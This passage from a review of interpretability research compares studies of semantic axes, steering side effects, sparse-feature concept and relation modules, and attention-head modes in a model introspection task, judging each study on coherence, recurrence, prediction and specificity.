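Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on different scales are strongly related. If people rate a word as soft, they also tend to rate it as kind. Three dimensions, roughly good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive, account for much of the variation across dozens of scales.

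Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure inside models. They built 32 semantic axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between a model's states for ten pairs of opposites. The positions of 360 words on these axes correlated with people's ratings of the same words, with correlations from about 0.3 to just over 0.8 depending on the axis.

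The first three principal components of the 32 axes explained over 45% of their variance in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the axes were all at right angles, three components would explain 3/32, or 9.4%. The first component corresponded closely to the distinction between good and bad, while the other two matched the human dimensions less well individually. The dominant component among these axes therefore has much the same meaning as the sentiment direction.

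In an earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found a similar pattern in the embedding, before the first layer. They placed 301 words on 28 axes in three Gemma 3 models, and three components explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' positions. In the 12B model, the cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the relations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 people.

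#### Steering one axis and measuring the others

Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the state of a word along one axis, rather than removing any of these components, and measured how the model rated the word on the other axes. For instance, they asked whether the model associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Then they pushed the state towards "beautiful" by 33% of its length wherever "piano" appeared in the prompt, and measured the probabilities again. They did not edit the final token, so the push could affect the answer only through the representation of the word.

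The shift on each scale grew with the cosine between its axis and the steered one, as geometry would suggest. If f and g are axes of length 1, pushing a state of length 100 by 33 units along f raises its component along g by 33 times their cosine, f · g. That is 9.9 units if the cosine is 0.3 and none if it is 0. The geometry guarantees only the change in the state, but the experiment adds evidence that later layers use the state in roughly the way the axes suggest.

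The effects on other scales were much weaker in the 70B model, but the effects on the steered scale itself were also weaker, by about a factor of ten. The larger model seems to be harder to steer in general, so its axes are not necessarily more independent. In Qwen3 1.7B, many shifts looked close to zero because the original probabilities were already near 0 or 1. This cluster of near-zero effects disappeared when the shifts were measured in logits.

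Kozlowski and colleagues found the same result in the embedding study when they shifted the list of numbers that first represents a word in the model, then restored its original length. In the smallest model, ratings on the most closely aligned scales moved by about 10 percentage points. They also examined whitening, a transformation that makes directions more independent and reduces these side effects. Whitening lowered agreement with human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that some of the overlap between axes is part of what the words mean.

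#### Is a broad change still coherent?

If steering makes a word more beautiful, one would expect the word to become somewhat softer and kinder too. A model in which nothing else changed would be using "beautiful" in an odd way. A change that affects many scales can therefore be reasonable even when it seems to fail the condition that little else changes. For example, if steering moves the target scale by 10 points and ten related scales by 3 points each, the specificity score described at the start is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks poor.

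It seems reasonable to call such a change coherent if the researcher predicts the shift on every scale before the test. Otherwise, almost any side effect could be called "related". The human survey is a better source for these predictions than the researcher's intuition because it doesn't depend on the model. Specificity would then depend on how far the observed shifts differ from the predicted ones.

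A removal needs a further check, because losing a component and general damage to the model can both move ratings towards the middle. If the good–bad and kind–cruel axes have a cosine of 0.3, removing good–bad changes a word's position on the kind–cruel axis by −0.3 times its original position on the good–bad axis, with both positions measured from the average word.

| Word (invented amounts) | Good–bad before | Kind–cruel before | Kind–cruel after removing good–bad |
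|---|---|---|---|
| "puppy" | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| "thief" | −5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| "surgery" | 5 | −2 | −3.5 |

"Puppy" and "thief" move towards the middle, as they would if the model were losing its ability to rate words. "Surgery" moves away from the middle because it is good but not gentle, and general damage would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Scales at right angles to good–bad provide another check, since the removal should not change them, while general damage would flatten them too.

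Outside word ratings, cosines may be much less useful for predicting side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examines how steering one behaviour affects others in Gemma and Qwen models. For behaviours not used to fit the prediction, the cosine between directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of five alternatives explained 23%. A low cosine was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

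Side effects can be asymmetric. Steering behaviour A may change B strongly while steering B hardly changes A. The cosine between the two directions is the same in both orders, so it cannot capture this difference. Word ratings are a favourable case for predicting side effects from cosines, because the scales all have the same form and the model answers with a single word. A researcher who removes a persona or sentiment direction should therefore measure the side effects instead of inferring them from cosines.

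### Concepts and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed much narrower components. To name the capital of China, a model has to combine a concept (China) with a relation (capital of). The researchers looked in Gemma 2 2B for one group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for the concept and another for the relation.

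They kept the five most active features at each token in each layer, and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. The modules are the connected groups that remained. For most prompts, removing two or three of the modules changed the output, as measured by KL divergence, far more than removing any of the others, so these modules were dominant by effect on the output.

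Removing a module meant setting all its features to zero. The table shows the most probable next tokens afterwards.

| Prompt | Intact model | Without the concept module | Without the relation module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Spanish for "love" | Amor 41%, amor 19% | quotation mark 5.9%, El 4.9%, La 4.4% | Love 42%, love 14%, I 13% |

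Without the China module, the model still named capitals, but of other countries. Without the capital module, it still referred to China but no longer gave a clear answer. Without the Spanish module, it repeated the English word. The China and capital removals act as controls for each other, because general damage to the model would not remove the country in one case and the question in the other.

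The researchers also removed one module while amplifying another, for example replacing the China module with the Nigeria module. They used a different prompt format from the one they had taken the modules from. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the answer for the new combination.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
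| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb forms and synonyms | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Changing only the most influential feature of each module worked less well, with success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% for country facts. The information therefore seems to be spread over several features, and testing only one would underestimate it.

To test specificity, Deng and colleagues removed modules for each task and measured accuracy on all three tasks, which had been 100% before removal. Removing modules for country facts left accuracy at 93% or higher on every task, including questions about other countries and facts. Removing modules for verbs reduced accuracy to 63% on verbs, but also to 64% on translation and 73% on country facts. The name "verb module" is therefore doubtful, since the other tasks evidently depend on those features too.

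Two choices make the successes look somewhat stronger. For country facts, the researchers selected modules partly because removing them changed the answer in an interpretable way, so the ablation examples are not an independent test. The steering results are better evidence because they used a new prompt format. The researchers also excluded the most frequently active features, whose removal in preliminary experiments made the output ungrammatical and meaningless. The clean results therefore don't cover components that dominate by how often they are active.

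The features' automatic descriptions were a poor guide to what the modules did. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. The researchers had to name the modules by their effects.

### Leading modes in an introspection task

Some language models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal states. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a direction for some concept to the state of one token, without changing the text. The model had to report which token's state had changed, or answer "none".

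In each of three models they identified 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports a position at all. An attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from the tokens so far. Adding the concept changes both the values and the weights, and the researchers split the change in the head's output into a term for each. They then used singular value decomposition to break the value term into modes. A mode contributes

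μ (x · a) y,

where μ is its size, x is a pattern over the tokens, a is the list of attention weights and y is the direction it writes to the output. A large mode can therefore contribute little if the head's attention doesn't match its pattern.

In each head, Zou and colleagues removed either the five modes with the largest μ or all the others. The table gives the share of correct reports for concepts that the models locate relatively well.

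| Model | Before | Without the five leading modes | Without the other modes | Without the whole value term | Leading modes' share of the term's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 5.1% | 44.6% | 4.4% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 54.3% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 13.5% | 81.2% | 13.9% | 82% |

In every model, removing the five leading modes had nearly the same effect as removing the whole term. Removing the other modes lowered the score by less than 4 points, although they made up between 18% and 47% of the term's squared length. The Llama result helps control for size because the two removals were almost equally large, yet removing the leading modes lowered the score by 11.9 points and removing the others lowered it by 2.2.

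The effect was much smaller in Llama than in the other two models. Removing both terms cancels the entire change in those heads' outputs, yet 49.8% of reports were still correct, so Llama must be able to use other routes for this task.

Most of the lost reports turned into "none" instead of wrong positions. The share of cases in which Gemma named any position fell from 84% to 14%. This fits the researchers' earlier proposal that these heads control whether a report occurs. But the test scored only the eleven allowed answers, so it can't show whether the model would still have written sensible text.

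The modes also differ from the other components in this section in that the researchers computed them afresh for every trial and every head, so "the first mode" isn't a fixed direction with a fixed meaning. The experiment shows that a few large modes carry most of the useful signal, but it doesn't show what any of them represents.

The size of a concept's leading modes did not alone determine how well a model located the concept. These modes were at most 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts as for poorly located ones, but their match with the attention weights was up to 3.85 times as strong.

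### The studies compared

The studies are strongest on prediction and recurrence, and weakest on showing that little else changes. The experiments in earlier sections have similar gaps. The Llama 2 removal produced well-formed replies, but nobody had predicted the change. The language-subspace edit raised accuracy but also changed the language of many answers. The derailment result held on new items but lacked a control of known size.

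Several studies below scored only a choice between fixed answers. That makes the score precise, but it hides any damage to free text.

| Study and intervention | Output well formed? | Recurs across inputs? | Predicted beforehand? | Little else changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues: removed a sentiment direction | Unclear, since the score compares two labels | Yes, on short and long reviews | Yes | Not reported in the main text |
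| Radwan: removed PC1 of emotion averages | Accuracy alone can't show this | In three models, with very different effect sizes | Yes | Accuracy on one task can't show this |
| Khan and colleagues: removed part of an emotion space | Unclear, since the score compares two labels | Significant for tweets, not for film reviews | Yes, though they call the analysis exploratory | Sentiment accuracy can't show this |
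| Lu and colleagues: added and limited the Assistant Axis | Yes at moderate doses, with theatrical prose at extreme ones | Yes, in three models | The change of persona was, the theatrical style apparently not | Yes for limiting, on four benchmarks |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline: added semantic axes | Unclear, since the score compares two words | Yes, in four models | Yes, from the cosines | No, but related ratings shift in proportion to the cosine |
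| Deng and colleagues: removed and amplified modules | Mostly, after they excluded the most frequently active features | Yes for countries, less so for verbs | Partly, since they chose some modules by their effect | Yes for country facts, no for verbs |
| Zou and colleagues: removed leading modes | Unclear, since the score covers eleven answers | Yes, but weakly in Llama | Yes, as a fall in reports | Not established by the reporting task |
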